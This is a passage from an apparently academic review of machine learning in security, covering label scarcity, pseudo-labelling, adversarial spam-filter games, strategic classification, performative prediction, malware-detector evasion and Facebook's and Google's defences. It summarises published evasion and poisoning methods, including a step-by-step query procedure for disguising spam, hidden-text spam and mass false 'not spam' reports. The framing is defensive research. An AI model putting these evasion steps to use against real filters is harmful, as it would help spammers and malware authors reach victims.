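Experts can label only a small part of what arrives, and many researchers report a lack of good training data. Kanchi, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Data Challenges in ML-based Security Tasks Using Generative AI*, reviewed 35 papers on security classifiers from leading venues. In 32 of them, the researchers reported at least one data problem that had hurt performance. Limited or biased training data affected 20 papers, and concept drift affected 14. Kanchi and colleagues tried adding synthetic examples, which helped on some tasks. But most of the methods for generating them failed on three tasks whose difficulties included wrong labels, sparse features and overlapping classes.

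A common figure for the labeling budget is 80 malware samples a day. Pendlebury and colleagues cite it as the number an average company could label, and Amalapuram, Shresta and colleagues (2026), in *SEED*, as the number a typical analyst can review. Both cite Miller and colleagues, who chose 80 as a setting for an experiment in which a program stood in for the expert by revealing each sample's final label. They did not measure anyone's work, so the figure is weak evidence of how fast real analysts work.

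The experiment shows that a few good labels can help. Ten reviews a day raised recall from 72% to 77% at the same false positive rate, and 80 raised it to 89%. With a simulated reviewer who recognised 90% of malware and mislabelled 5% of benign programs as malware, recall was 82%.

When people can review only a limited number of cases, active learning tries to choose the ones that will improve the model most. The usual method, uncertainty sampling, picks the cases closest to the classifier's decision boundary. Miller and colleagues instead sent reviewers the highest-scoring programs that their system had not labelled malicious. The system labelled a program malicious if enough antivirus products flagged it or the classifier was confident, and treated the rest as benign unless a reviewer disagreed, so a review could change a label only by finding malware. Together with two other changes, this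 choice raised recall by 17 percentage points over uncertainty sampling at a 0.1% false positive rate.

Uncertainty sampling has worked well on other data. In *ADAPT*, Alam, Piplai and Rastogi (2025) gave XGBoost, a decision-tree program similar to LightGBM, 50 new labels a month for Android apps from 2020 and 2021. Its F1 was 0.625 when they chose the 50 apps at random and 0.813 when they chose the apps it was least certain about.

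### Training on the classifier's own guesses

Pseudo-labelling needs no new expert labels. The classifier labels new cases itself, and its developers retrain it on the guesses it was most confident about. ADAPT does this once a month:

1. The current classifier scores the month's unlabelled samples. ADAPT has a confidence threshold for each class, which for XGBoost on one Android dataset started at 0.97 for "benign" and 0.70 for "malicious". It moves each threshold towards the classifier's average confidence in that month's guesses of the same class.
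2. It keeps a guess only if the classifier's confidence exceeds the adjusted threshold for that class.
3. It creates extra samples by swapping some features with those of other samples in the same class, and discards any that the classifier would now label differently.
4. It blends pairs of samples and their labels, which makes the classifier less overconfident.
5. It retrains the classifier on all of these together with the original labelled data.

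The threshold for malware is lower because malware changes more than benign software. A strict threshold would exclude the new variants that the classifier most needs to learn.

The table gives F1 scores for XGBoost on five datasets. The last column gives the scores after retraining with the true labels, but without steps 3 and 4.

| Test data | Never retrained | ADAPT | Retrained with true labels |
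|---|---|---|---|
| Android, 2020–2021 | 0.449 | 0.571 | 0.683 |
| Android, 2013–2018 | 0.665 | 0.732 | 0.855 |
| Windows (BODMAS), 2020 | 0.992 | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| Windows (EMBER), 2018 | 0.923 | 0.935 | 0.931 |
| PDF files, 2012 | 0.979 | 0.986 | 0.992 |

On the Android data, where drift was strongest, ADAPT recovered about a third to a half of the improvement that true labels would have brought. With 50 well-chosen true labels a month, adding pseudo-labels raised F1 on the newer Android data only from 0.813 to 0.817. These two scores come from a separate experiment and can't be compared with the table, since they exceed even the result with all the true labels. Still, pseudo-labels seem to add little once experts supply a few useful labels.

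### When pseudo-labels spread errors

If a classifier confidently labels a new malware family as benign, pseudo-labelling adds those wrong labels to the training data. The retrained model then makes the same mistake with higher confidence and mislabels more of the family the next month. Researchers call this self-poisoning. Attackers can also cause it on purpose by planting suitable samples.

An earlier system, DroidEvolver, relied entirely on its own labels after its initial training. Alam and colleagues cite a later study in which its performance collapsed once the test data had a realistic proportion of malware. In their own tests, another self-training method flagged 91.8% of the benign files in EMBER as malware. On the PDF data, it missed 80% of the malware, while classifiers that were never retrained missed 3% to 4%.

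ADAPT reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. On the older Android data, its wrong "malicious" labels became more common over time, especially after four years. With ADAPT, XGBoost missed 22% of malware instead of 43%, but its false positive rate rose from 0.97% to 2.26%.

Pseudo-labelling is safest when change is gradual and the classifier's confidence is a good guide to whether it is right. New variants then resemble samples the classifier can already identify, and each round of training can extend the range it identifies a little. Pseudo-labelling fails when the relation between features and labels changes, as when banking apps start requesting the permissions that used to indicate spyware. A classifier that labels these apps as spyware with high confidence will become more confident in the error after training on its own labels. More unlabelled data cannot correct the error, but experts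 can detect it by checking a random sample of the pseudo-labels.

SEED uses true labels for 20% of the samples in its first months of data. It matches each unlabelled sample to the most similar labelled one, leaves out samples with no close match, and trains a neural network to treat each matched pair alike. Wrong matches can still introduce errors into the training. In later months, experts label a fixed number of samples. Amalapuram and colleagues first tried choosing those farthest from the known examples, but most turned out to be benign and the detector got worse. They therefore chose samples close to known examples, half near benign software and half near malware.

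The scores below compare SEED with HCL, which trains a network to place samples of the same class close together. They are AUT for malware in the later months, with 100 new labels a month. The monthly measure is the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises precision and recall over all thresholds.

| Dataset | HCL, all early labels | HCL, 20% of early labels | SEED, 20% of early labels |
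|---|---|---|---|
| BODMAS | 0.795 | 0.613 | 0.810 |
| Android, 2019–2021 | 0.879 | 0.780 | 0.855 |
| Android, 2012–2018 | 0.958 | 0.948 | 0.930 |

With few early labels, SEED did much better than HCL on the first two datasets and slightly worse on the third. On the 2019–2021 Android data, SEED's lead was largest when labels were scarcest. It scored 0.839 against HCL's 0.536 with 50 labels a month, and 0.855 against 0.821 with 150. Each figure is an average of only three runs.

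SEED can also wait one, three or eleven months before adding new labels to the store of past examples that it reuses in training. The delay gives antivirus verdicts time to settle but makes the store less current.

The type of classifier may matter more than any of these labelling methods. On BODMAS, where SEED scored 0.810, Alam and colleagues' XGBoost reached an F1 of 0.992 after training on three months of fully labelled data, with no updates. The measures, test periods and numbers of labels differ, but HCL scored only 0.795 even with all the early labels. Defenders should test a simple tree-based model on the labels they already have before buying more or adopting a complex method that needs fewer.

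## An opponent who reacts to the classifier

In security, the classifier itself is one cause of change in the data. When a filter blocks a spammer's messages, the spammer loses sales and may reword the messages to win them back. Researchers use the term adaptive adversary for an opponent who changes behaviour in response to a deployed classifier. Evasion means altering an attack so that the classifier labels it benign.

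The argument that such opponents undermine ordinary machine learning rests on three premises:

1. Attackers gain when a classifier mistakes their attacks for benign activity.
2. They can find out, at least roughly, what the classifier lets through.
3. They can change the features it relies on, at a cost smaller than the gain.

If all three premises hold, attackers will change what they do once the classifier is in use. The attacks it then faces differ from those in its training data, so a test on held-out data from before deployment overstates its performance. Retraining on the new attacks may not end the problem, because the retrained classifier gives attackers a reason to change again. The size of the effect depends on the gains and costs, so the premises alone don't establish it.

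### The game between a filter and a spammer

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, turned this argument into a game with explicit payoffs. Let x be a message, y its true class, A(x) the message after the spammer has altered it, and C the filter's verdict. Averaged over all messages, the two sides receive:

filter's payoff = average of [U_C(C(A(x)), y) − cost of measuring the features used]

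spammer's payoff = average of [U_A(C(A(x)), y) − W(x, A(x))]

U_C is positive for correct classifications and negative for incorrect ones. U_A is positive when spam gets through. W is the total cost of the spammer's changes, including lost effectiveness, since a message that no longer describes the product will not sell it. Legitimate senders change nothing, so A(x) = x for their mail.

The filter in this game is naive Bayes, which treats words as independent clues, much as Graham's filter did. It adds up the log-odds of each feature, the logarithm of how much more likely that feature is in spam than in legitimate mail, and flags the message if the total exceeds a threshold. The spammer therefore looks for the cheapest set of changes that brings the total down to the threshold, and makes them only if they cost less than evasion is worth.

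Suppose that a message is 2.0 log-odds over the threshold, that getting it through is worth 4 to the spammer, and that three changes are possible:

| Change | Log-odds removed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 1 |
| B | 1.5 | 2 |
| C | 2.5 | 5 |

Neither A nor B is enough alone. Together they remove 2.3, which is more than the gap of 2.0, and they cost 3, which leaves the spammer a profit of 1. C alone would also work, but it costs more than evasion is worth. If the defender stops relying on the feature behind B and the gap stays at 2.0, the spammer would have to use C and would lose by evading.

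The gap stays near 2.0 if B adds an innocent-looking word that the original message lacked, because ignoring that word hardly affects the original's score. But if B deletes an incriminating word, that word was supplying about 1.5 of the score. Ignoring it shrinks the gap to 0.5, and the spammer can then evade with A alone at a cost of 1. Dropping a feature because attackers can manipulate it may therefore lower the cost of evasion. The defender could instead lower the threshold by 0.4. This would widen the gap to 2.4, slightly more than A and B together can close, but it would also flag more legitimate mail.

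### Twenty added words

Dalvi and colleagues also worked out the filter's best reply to a spammer who plays this way. For each incoming message x′, their adversary-aware filter finds the spam messages that the spammer would have turned into x′ and adds up their probabilities:

P_A(x′ | spam) = sum of P(x | spam) over all x for which A(x) = x′

A message that scores just under the old threshold and contains a few oddly innocent words then becomes suspicious, because many spam messages would look like this.

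They tested both filters on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages sent to a linguistics mailing list. The simulated spammer gained 20 points for getting a message through and lost 1 point for each word added or replaced with a synonym, so it could make about 20 changes before losing more than it gained. In another variant, it lost 0.1 points for each character in the words it added. The table shows how many of the 481 spam messages each filter missed when the penalty for flagging a legitimate message was ten times the penalty for missing a spam message.

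| Spammer's tactic | Ordinary filter | Adversary-aware filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | not reported |
| Add words, 1 per word | 481 | 93 |
| Add words, 0.1 per character | 477 | 94 |
| Swap synonyms | 408 | 164 |

The ordinary filter's recall fell from 80% to zero when the spammer could add about 20 words. The adversary-aware filter restored almost all of that recall and wrongly flagged at most one legitimate message in any of the three scenarios, compared with two for the ordinary filter. These results are close to a best case, though, because the filter was given the spammer's exact costs and the spammer assumed that the filter had not adapted.

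When both sides kept adapting, neither settled on a fixed strategy. In each round, the spammer added the words that the latest filter associated most strongly with legitimate mail. Those words then became common in spam, so the next filter stopped associating them with legitimate mail and the spammer switched to others. Once the first words had disappeared from spam, the filter associated them with legitimate mail again, and the spammer returned to them. The filter's average payoff alternated between two values, but the adversary-aware filter did better than an ordinary one in every round.

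### Learning about a filter from its answers

Dalvi and colleagues assumed that the spammer knows the filter perfectly. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called this unrealistic and studied how much an attacker can learn by experiment. Their spammer sends test messages to an account behind the filter, sees which ones arrive, and wants to disguise a particular spam message with as few word changes as possible. The procedure needs one spam message and one legitimate message that gets through:

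1. Start from the legitimate message and list every word in which it differs from the spam.
2. Undo these differences one at a time, keeping each reversal if the message still gets through.
3. Look for two remaining differences that a single other change can replace.
4. Repeat until no step brings the message closer to the original spam.

Lowd and Meek proved that their attack on linear filters, which add up a weight for each word, needs at most twice the minimum number of changes. They tested it on two filters trained on 500,000 user-labelled Hotmail messages. Using only the 1,000 most common English words, the attacker needed a median of 34 word changes and about 25,000 test messages against naive Bayes, and 12 changes and about 10,000 test messages against a maximum entropy model, another linear filter. These medians exclude the 16% of runs against naive Bayes and 28% against the maximum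 entropy model in which the attacker failed at the outset because no permitted word change altered the verdict.

A spammer who will send millions of emails may be able to send ten thousand as tests, but a thief can't try a stolen card ten thousand times. Providers can also limit or watch for such probing. But Lowd and Meek designed the procedure to be easy to analyse, and they expected that an attacker with knowledge of the field would need considerably fewer tests. They left open whether what an attacker learns about a filter would still be useful after the filter is retrained.

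The second premise is therefore strongest where attackers can easily get many verdicts from the classifier, as with email. It is weaker for intrusion detection because, as *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out, organisations don't design their detectors for outsiders to query.

### Drift, noise and the worst case

An attacker's adaptation is a form of concept drift in which the change depends on the classifier the defender deploys. Dalvi and colleagues noted that methods for handling drift don't account for this dependence. Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues made the same criticism of later drift research in *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018), and added that attackers may also try to evade the drift monitor.

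This dependence limits what defenders can learn from recorded data. If the drift doesn't depend on the classifier, defenders can replay the same stream to two classifiers to see which would have done better, as TESSERACT does. If attackers respond to the classifier, a different classifier would have led to a different stream, which the recording doesn't contain. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) addresses the problem of recognising drift caused by a model's own predictions.

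Random noise is much less of a threat to a filter than a spammer is. Typing errors and damaged files change features regardless of the effect on the score, so some changes make a message look more like spam and others less. The spammer makes only changes that help, starting with those that help most for the effort they take. A filter that still works when 20 random words are added to a message may fail when the spammer chooses the words.

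Worst-case robustness errs in the other direction, by preparing a model for an opponent who benefits from every error, when real attackers benefit only from some. Developers usually seek it through adversarial training, in which they train a model on inputs altered, within some limit, to cause as many errors as possible. Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld (2024), in *Adversaries With Incentives*, measured the effect on accuracy using a standard set of photographs in ten classes. An ordinary model classified 93.1% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 79.8% for an adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained model's accuracy fell to 45.5% against an opponent who gained from any mistake, but averaged 69.9% against opponents who gained from only one particular wrong label for each class.

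A spammer gains when spam passes as legitimate mail, and usually has no reason to get other people's mail blocked. Costs also limit which changes a spammer would make. In the toy case, a worst-case defence would guard against change C even though no profit-seeking spammer would make it.

### Strategic classification

This problem can also arise when the people being classified aren't criminals. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) begins with the finding that children from homes with many books do better at school. If a school used this to select pupils, parents could buy books. In the paper's model, a "Jury" publishes a classifier, and a "Contestant" sees it and may change their features. The Contestant gets 1 for acceptance or −1 for rejection, minus a penalty for any changes, so they will change their features to turn a rejection into an acceptance if the penalty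 is below 2. The Jury scores a point for each verdict that is right about the Contestant's original features, so it has to allow for these changes when it chooses a classifier.

Suppose each book costs 0.1, families will spend anything less than 2 to get in, and the school wants children whose homes originally had at least 50 books. If it sets the threshold at 50, every family with 31 or more books will get in, since even a family with 31 needs only 19 more, which cost 1.9. If it sets the threshold at 69, a family with 50 books will buy 19 more, but a family with 49 won't buy the 20 it needs, because they cost 2. The school's decisions are all correct again, although families with 50 to 68 books have to buy some that they don't want.

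This remedy works because deserving applicants also respond to the rule. A spam filter can't use it so easily. In Dalvi's game, legitimate senders never respond to the filter, so a stricter threshold blocks those who fall between the old and new limits.

The book example has what Hardt and colleagues call a separable cost function:

c(x, y) = max(0, c₂(y) − c₁(x))

Here x is the starting point, y is the end point, and c₁ and c₂ assign a number to each. For such costs, the paper gives an efficient method that comes arbitrarily close to the best possible result. For costs in general, it proves that even getting close to the best classifier is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false.

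Separable costs are a restrictive assumption because, as *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) points out, they imply that for any two feature values, at least one can be changed into the other at no cost. This is plausible when the feature is the number of books a family owns, since the family can throw books away at no cost. It is less plausible when a spammer replaces one selling point with another, since either version may sell less well to some readers.

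Hardt and colleagues tested their method on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They assumed that spammers could easily write more words but would find it hard to leave out links or phone numbers, which spam often needs to earn money. They then deliberately gave their algorithm incorrect information about how hard features were to change. It still beat a standard linear classifier when spammers changed their reviews only a little. This suggests that a defender needs only a rough idea of which features are hard to change. But the experiment used a formula to simulate the spammers' responses.

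Hardt and colleagues consider keeping the classifier secret an unreliable defense against such opponents, because information leaks and outsiders can often learn about a classifier from its decisions, as Lowd and Meek's experiment illustrates.

### When repeated retraining settles

Most organisations deploy a model, collect the resulting data and retrain, without calculating how their opponents will respond. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) examines when this process settles on a stable model. It calls a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome being predicted. For example, a bank that predicts a default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Strategic classification is a special case of performative prediction.

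Let θ stand for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from deploying that model. Each round of retraining finds the best model for the data that the last one produced:

θ_{t+1} = the θ that minimises average loss on D(θ_t)

A model θ* is performatively stable if it minimises average loss on D(θ*), the data that results from deploying it. Retraining on that data then returns the same model.

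Whether retraining reaches such a point depends on three quantities. The sensitivity ε limits how far the data can move for each unit of change in the parameters. The smoothness β limits how abruptly the slope of the loss changes with the data or the parameters. The strong convexity γ is the least curvature that the loss has around its minimum. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable point if

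ε < γ/β

Each round then multiplies the distance to that point by at most εβ/γ. If the condition fails, retraining may never settle.

Suppose the best weight for some word is 1 when spammers ignore the filter, and each unit of weight in this month's filter lowers next month's best weight by k. If θ_t is the weight in month t, retraining gives θ_{t+1} = 1 − kθ_t. If k is 0.5, the weights go 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 and approach two thirds. If k is 1, they alternate between 1 and 0 forever, as in Dalvi's repeated game. With squared error as the loss, the condition for convergence is exactly k < 1.

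Slower updates can help. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes versions of retraining that prevent large jumps between models. In the example with k = 1, moving the weight only halfway to its new best value each month takes it from 1 to 0.5, where it stays. But a filter that updates more slowly also takes longer to respond to a new attack.

Perdomo and colleagues ran a simulation with data on 18,357 loan applicants, who could manipulate three of their ten features. Retraining converged within a few rounds when applicants responded weakly, but failed to converge when they responded strongly.

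Two features of security make the guarantee hard to rely on. First, small changes to a filter can produce large responses. In the toy case, lowering the threshold by 0.4 makes evasion unprofitable at once, and if many spammers have the same costs, they will all stop or switch tactics together. The response is smoother if their costs differ. Second, attackers can invent new tools between deployments. This breaks the assumption that D(θ) stays fixed over time, so that deploying the same model twice produces the same data.

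A stable filter may also be a poor one. If spammers have learned to copy ordinary mail closely, retraining may return the same weights while most spam gets through. Perdomo and colleagues proved that every stable model is close to the best achievable one when the loss is strongly convex and the data change only slightly in response to the model. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which methods for finding stable models converge to the worst possible model, measured on the data that model produces.

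Later work has extended stability results to more methods. According to *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), any online learning method converges to stability if its total excess loss, compared with the best fixed model in hindsight, grows more slowly than the number of rounds. This result also concerns stability and does not guarantee that the classifier catches many attacks.

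### Does handling drift protect against evasion?

*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) tested whether AdvDA, a detector built to cope with drift, also resists evasion. A detector that adapts every month might be expected to do so, since drift and evasion both involve unfamiliar malware. AdvDA converts each program into an image and trains a neural network to represent old and new programs so similarly that a second network can't distinguish them. The "adversarial" in its full name, adversarial domain adaptation, refers to this contest between networks, not to attackers.

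Li and colleagues used Windows malware from March to December 2024. In each month, between 27% and 50% of the malware families had not appeared the month before. They trained the detector on data from March to May, updated it each month from July to November with 500 newly labelled programs, and tested it on the following month. They then attacked it in two ways:

- Projected gradient descent (PGD) requires full access to the network. It uses the network's gradients, which show how each pixel affects the result, to alter every pixel by a tiny amount.
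- MalGuise sees only the detector's confidence score. It searches for harmless extra instructions to insert into the program, which must still work and may grow by at most 5%.

They also retrained the detector on examples of each attack. The table gives averages over five months and over three false positive rates between 0.5% and 2%. The PGD figures are for attacks that change each pixel by at most 2/255 of its range.

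| Extra training | Evasion with PGD | Evasion with MalGuise | Recall without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% |
| Against PGD, old and new data | 3.2% | 13.8% | 66.6% |
| Against MalGuise, new data only | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% |
| Against MalGuise, old and new data | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% |

Adapting to drift gave no protection against PGD, and training against either attack did not help against the other. Protection against PGD was also narrow. When Li and colleagues allowed pixel changes four times as large, the detector in the second row let through 75.9% of the altered malware.

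The 100% figure is a poor measure of practical danger, because PGD alters the image and not the program. An attacker would still have to build a working program that produces that image. MalGuise is the more realistic attack, and the detector did fairly well against it without any extra training. On the same collection of malware, MalGuise evaded MalConv, an older detector with no drift adaptation, more than 90% of the time.

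That difference could come from drift adaptation, the detectors' different designs, or both. MalConv reads raw bytes, while AdvDA uses an image network that tends to be insensitive to small local changes. Li and colleagues think that both this network and the adaptation helped, but they did not attack the same network without adaptation, so their experiment can't separate the two effects. It does show that a detector designed for drift can still be completely vulnerable to one kind of attack.

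The evasion rates cover only malware that all nine versions of the detector had caught before the attack. Li and colleagues describe these as the most confidently detected samples, so the rates for all detected malware may be higher. But the detector already missed about 30% of malware without an attack. If the 12.9% evasion rate applied to everything it caught, MalGuise would add about 9 percentage points to that, so ordinary misses would be a bigger problem for this detector than evasion by MalGuise.

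### Unknown costs, imperfect play and attackers who never adapt

Defenders rarely know how hard evasion is for an attacker. Dalvi and colleagues thought each side could usually make a rough guess, and the Apontador results suggest that this may be enough. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) describes a learner that needs neither people's true features nor an estimate of how hard those features are to change. It improves by deploying a series of classifiers and observing how people respond. In security, though, each classifier deployed this way lets some attacks through.

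Dalvi's main game also lets each side adapt only once. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio work out the equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone. They find that the defender must randomise. If a shop always reviews orders of €500 or more, thieves will order goods for €499. When the limit varies unpredictably, thieves can't aim just below it, and a larger theft carries a larger risk. The attacker's best reply is to imitate only the kinds of normal behaviour that bring the highest rewards.

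Attackers who imitate benign behaviour can make a classifier harder to retrain. Sethi and colleagues argue that a classifier with a very narrow definition of normal behaviour is harder to evade, but that the attacks which do succeed look almost exactly like benign cases. The defender then has more trouble noticing them and training a replacement. They propose keeping some informative features out of the deployed classifier, so that attackers don't learn to imitate them and the defender can still use them to recognise new attacks.

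Real attackers probably don't play anything close to an equilibrium strategy. Dalvi and colleagues themselves called the assumption of optimal play highly unrealistic. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) reports abundant evidence that attackers use simple tactics. *A No-Defense Defense* cites Apruzzese as finding no concrete evidence of anyone using gradients to evade a real intrusion detector.

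This is a good reason to discount results like the 100% for PGD, but it doesn't refute the argument from the three premises, because an attacker can adapt without calculating anything. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) notes that attackers could try random changes and keep whichever works best. Adding ordinary words to spam is even simpler, and it defeated Dalvi's filter.

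Some attackers never adapt, which is a more serious challenge to the models. They may not notice that a filter is blocking them, or they may still earn enough from the messages that get through. In Dalvi's experiment, the ordinary filter missed 20% of unaltered spam and all of the spam with added words. If only 10% of spam came from senders who added words, the filter would miss about 28% overall, far less than in the main result.

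The adversary-aware filter could do much worse against such a mixture. Its formula assumes that any spammer who can profitably disguise a message will do so. It therefore assigns zero probability to spam that the ordinary filter would catch and that the sender could have profitably disguised, and passes it as legitimate. Dalvi and colleagues noted that this assumption reduces the number of legitimate messages flagged, but they did not report a test on unaltered spam. In the scenario with a fixed cost per word, the spammer could disguise every message that the ordinary filter caught, so by the formula the adversary-aware filter would pass all of them if they were sent undisguised. A defender could avoid this by running both filters and flagging a message if either one does, but would then have to accept the false positives of both.

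## How attackers adapt in practice and why speed of response counts

*Facebook Immune System*, a 2011 paper by Facebook engineers Stein, Chen and Mangla, describes how attackers and defenders respond to each other on a working platform, where software checked about 25 billion user actions a day for phishing, spam and other abuse. One important difference from ordinary machine learning, they wrote, is that the attacker who creates a pattern "does not want the pattern to be learned". Phishers try to hide whatever would give their messages away, while people who use a search engine want its ranking to improve and may give hints that help.

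### Facebook's attack cycle

Stein and colleagues describe the contest as a cycle of four phases. The attacker controls the first two, when the attack gets through, and the defender controls the last two, when it doesn't.

| Phase | What happens | In control | What the defender tries to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | The attack is running and the defender hasn't noticed it | Attacker | Shorten the phase with user reports and anomaly detection |
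| Detect | The defender has noticed and is preparing a response, for example by training a model | Attacker | Shorten it by building and installing models faster |
| Defense | The response works and the attacker hasn't noticed | Defender | Lengthen it by hiding the response |
| Mutate | The attacker has noticed and is looking for a way round | Defender | Lengthen it by relying on features that are expensive to change |

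Facebook could hide its response to a suspected phishing account by letting the account still see its own messages while nobody else could. An attacker who checked from that account would think the messages were still arriving.

The paper's main example is a phishing campaign from several years earlier. The phishers used hijacked accounts to send messages with predictable subject lines to hundreds of the owners' friends. The repeated text and high volume made the messages easy to filter, so the phishers broke up the text with punctuation, formatting code and images, and varied the channels they used. Facebook responded with features based on users' spam reports, the senders' network addresses and the strange formatting. The address features forced the attackers to send their traffic through networks of hijacked computers. The campaign ended, but similar ones followed.

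The cycle suggests a rough measure of how well a defence is doing. If the four phases last A, D, F and M hours, and a response blocks the attack completely, the attack gets through for this share of the time:

(A + D) / (A + D + F + M)

With made-up lengths of 8, 4, 24 and 36 hours, the share is 12 hours out of 72, or 17%. Defenders don't need to reduce the share to zero, because Stein and colleagues consider an attack beaten once it is no longer profitable.

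### A worse classifier today or a better one tomorrow

Stein and colleagues argue that the speed of detection and response can matter more than precision and recall. They compare a classifier with a 2% false positive rate today, when an attack affects 1,000 users, with one that has a 1% rate tomorrow, when the attack affects 100,000. Responding today wrongly affects 20 people, while waiting for the better classifier wrongly affects 1,000 and lets the attack reach another 99,000 users.

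In this example, halving the error rate is worth the wait only if the attack doesn't double in the meantime. An attack that grows a hundredfold in 24 hours doubles about every 3.6 hours, so the engineers would have to finish the improvement within that time. Such growth is plausible on a social network because every hijacked account gives the phisher a new set of friends to write to. In one attack that Stein and colleagues plot hour by hour, the volume climbed until the system detected the attack in the eighth hour, then fell as Facebook returned the accounts to their owners.

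The comparison assumes that the number of people exposed to mistakes grows with the attack. This is reasonable for a narrow response, such as locking every account that has posted a certain link, because more innocent people will have shared the link by tomorrow. But a classifier that checks all 25 billion mostly harmless actions a day would make about 500 million wrong decisions at a 2% false positive rate, however small the attack was. The argument therefore supports quick, imprecise responses only when they apply to a small part of the traffic.

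Defenders can also deploy the rough classifier now and replace it later. In the plotted attack, Facebook similarly applied its first response immediately and then improved it.

Responding quickly also matters because engineers who spend another day refining one classifier are not working on other current attacks. Meanwhile, the attack they are trying to detect changes, which makes their training data less relevant.

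Much of Facebook's system existed to save time. At first, adding a feature meant changing the program's code, reviewing and testing it, and sending it to thousands of machines. The engineers then built a small programming language that let them define a feature and load it while the system kept running. Within 10 to 15 milliseconds, the system could update a count of how often a link had appeared in the past hour. But counting the different users who had posted the link required a pass over the whole day's data, so that count could be a day old. Stein and colleagues thought the slower, more complex features were harder for attackers to adapt to, so the system used both kinds.

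### Features that are expensive to change

Developers normally choose features by how much they improve a classifier's accuracy, but Facebook also considered how much money or effort an attacker would need to change them. Stein (2011) put the ranking on a slide in *Protecting the Graph*: "Domains & URLs are cheap. Text is cheaper!" Network addresses are harder to replace, because an attacker has to hijack or rent other people's computers to get new ones.

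Suppose a text feature catches 95% of a phishing campaign on the first day, but the phishers reword their messages overnight and it catches only 10% from then on. A feature based on network addresses catches 70%, and the phishers need ten days to evade it. If they send the same number of messages each day, the text feature catches 18.5% over the ten days and the address feature 70%. A test on the first day's data would have ranked the text feature higher. Daily retraining on the new wording would narrow the gap, but messages would still get through each day until the new model was ready.

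How well a filter works depends heavily on whether the sender reacts to it, as Facebook found with chain letters. These could grow to between 1% and 5% of all communication on the site within minutes, but simple methods that look for similar text worked well against them. Stein and colleagues attribute this mainly to chain letters not being adversarial in the way phishing is. The people who forward them believe the message and have no reason to disguise it. Phishers had defeated text filters on the same site by adding punctuation.

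Features that are hard for attackers to fake eventually become easier to fake. Facebook's early classifiers for hijacked accounts relied heavily on network addresses and the distance between successive logins, until attackers began logging in through other people's computers. When malware runs on the victim's own machine, the network address can't distinguish attacker from victim because they share it, and Facebook found user reports most effective in those cases.

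### Evasion, probing and poisoning

Besides evading classifiers, attackers probe them by submitting test cases to see what gets through, and poison them by corrupting the data or feedback the classifiers learn from. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) reports cases of all three, mostly from Google's services.

One spammer tried to evade Gmail's filter by adding hidden text to each email that mentioned many reputable websites. The filter processed the hidden text, but the recipient saw only the advertisement. This improved on the added-words tactic in Dalvi's simulation because the extra words didn't spoil the message.

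Attackers can pay others to do their probing. Bursztein describes underground services that test a malicious file against all the antivirus products, and others that disguise files and guarantee that no product will detect them. He recommends that defenders reveal as little as possible about each decision, delay what they do reveal and limit how often anyone can test. But limits per account or network address have made accounts and addresses valuable, and attackers can now buy both on a black market. The limits still make an attack more expensive, but only by what the accounts and addresses cost there.

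The poisoning cases involve the buttons that let users correct a filter. Between late November 2017 and early 2018, Google saw at least four large-scale attempts to mislead Gmail's classifier by reporting huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam". Bursztein suggests three precautions:

- Limit how much any user or network address can contribute to the training data.
- Run the new classifier alongside the old one on the same traffic and look at where they differ.
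- Keep a curated set of attacks and normal messages that every new classifier must get right before release.

Limiting how much each account can contribute can be very effective. Suppose 1,000 spam accounts each make 500 false reports a day, while honest users make a million reports in total, so a third of the reports are false. If the provider counts at most five reports per account, and honest users rarely make more, the false share falls to about 0.5%. The spammers would need a hundred times as many accounts to restore their original share, so the defence depends on how hard it is to open or buy accounts.

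Other people abuse reports to hurt somebody else. In 2017, users of the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app to lower its ranking in the app stores. Bursztein also shows a black-market post about using Google to take out a competitor. Unlike most spammers, such attackers want false positives, so a classifier that relies on reports may penalize their victims.

This conflicts with the need for speed. Stein and colleagues count user feedback as one of the defender's two advantages, along with knowledge of what is normal across the whole site. Acting on reports at once shortens the attack phase, but it also lets false reports take effect immediately. Bursztein advises against basing penalties directly on reports. He would first check whether the reports are authentic and combine them with other evidence. Facebook considered each reporter's reputation and limited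 how many reports counted. Defenders can take these precautions and still keep much of the speed, because they can work out a reporter's reputation before an attack begins.

Some attacks arise for reasons unrelated to a classifier's weaknesses. When the price of bitcoin rose steeply in late 2017, many people tried to mine it on Google's cloud computers without paying, using stolen cards, hijacked accounts and free trials. Google had no past examples to train on, but its anomaly detection system detected the change because mining uses a computer's resources very differently from ordinary work. Sommer and Paxson doubted this method, but its success here fits their reasoning, since normal behaviour was regular enough for the attack to stand out.

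### How sophisticated are real attackers?

Most academic research on evasion concerns a more technical attacker, who uses a model's gradients to calculate the most effective change. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) questioned how well this view of attackers applies to deployed systems. Apruzzese and colleagues later looked for such attackers. They found none in a public database of AI incidents, so they asked a security company for data from its deep learning phishing detector. In July 2022 alone, the detector had sent experts about 9,000 samples that it could not classify with confidence.

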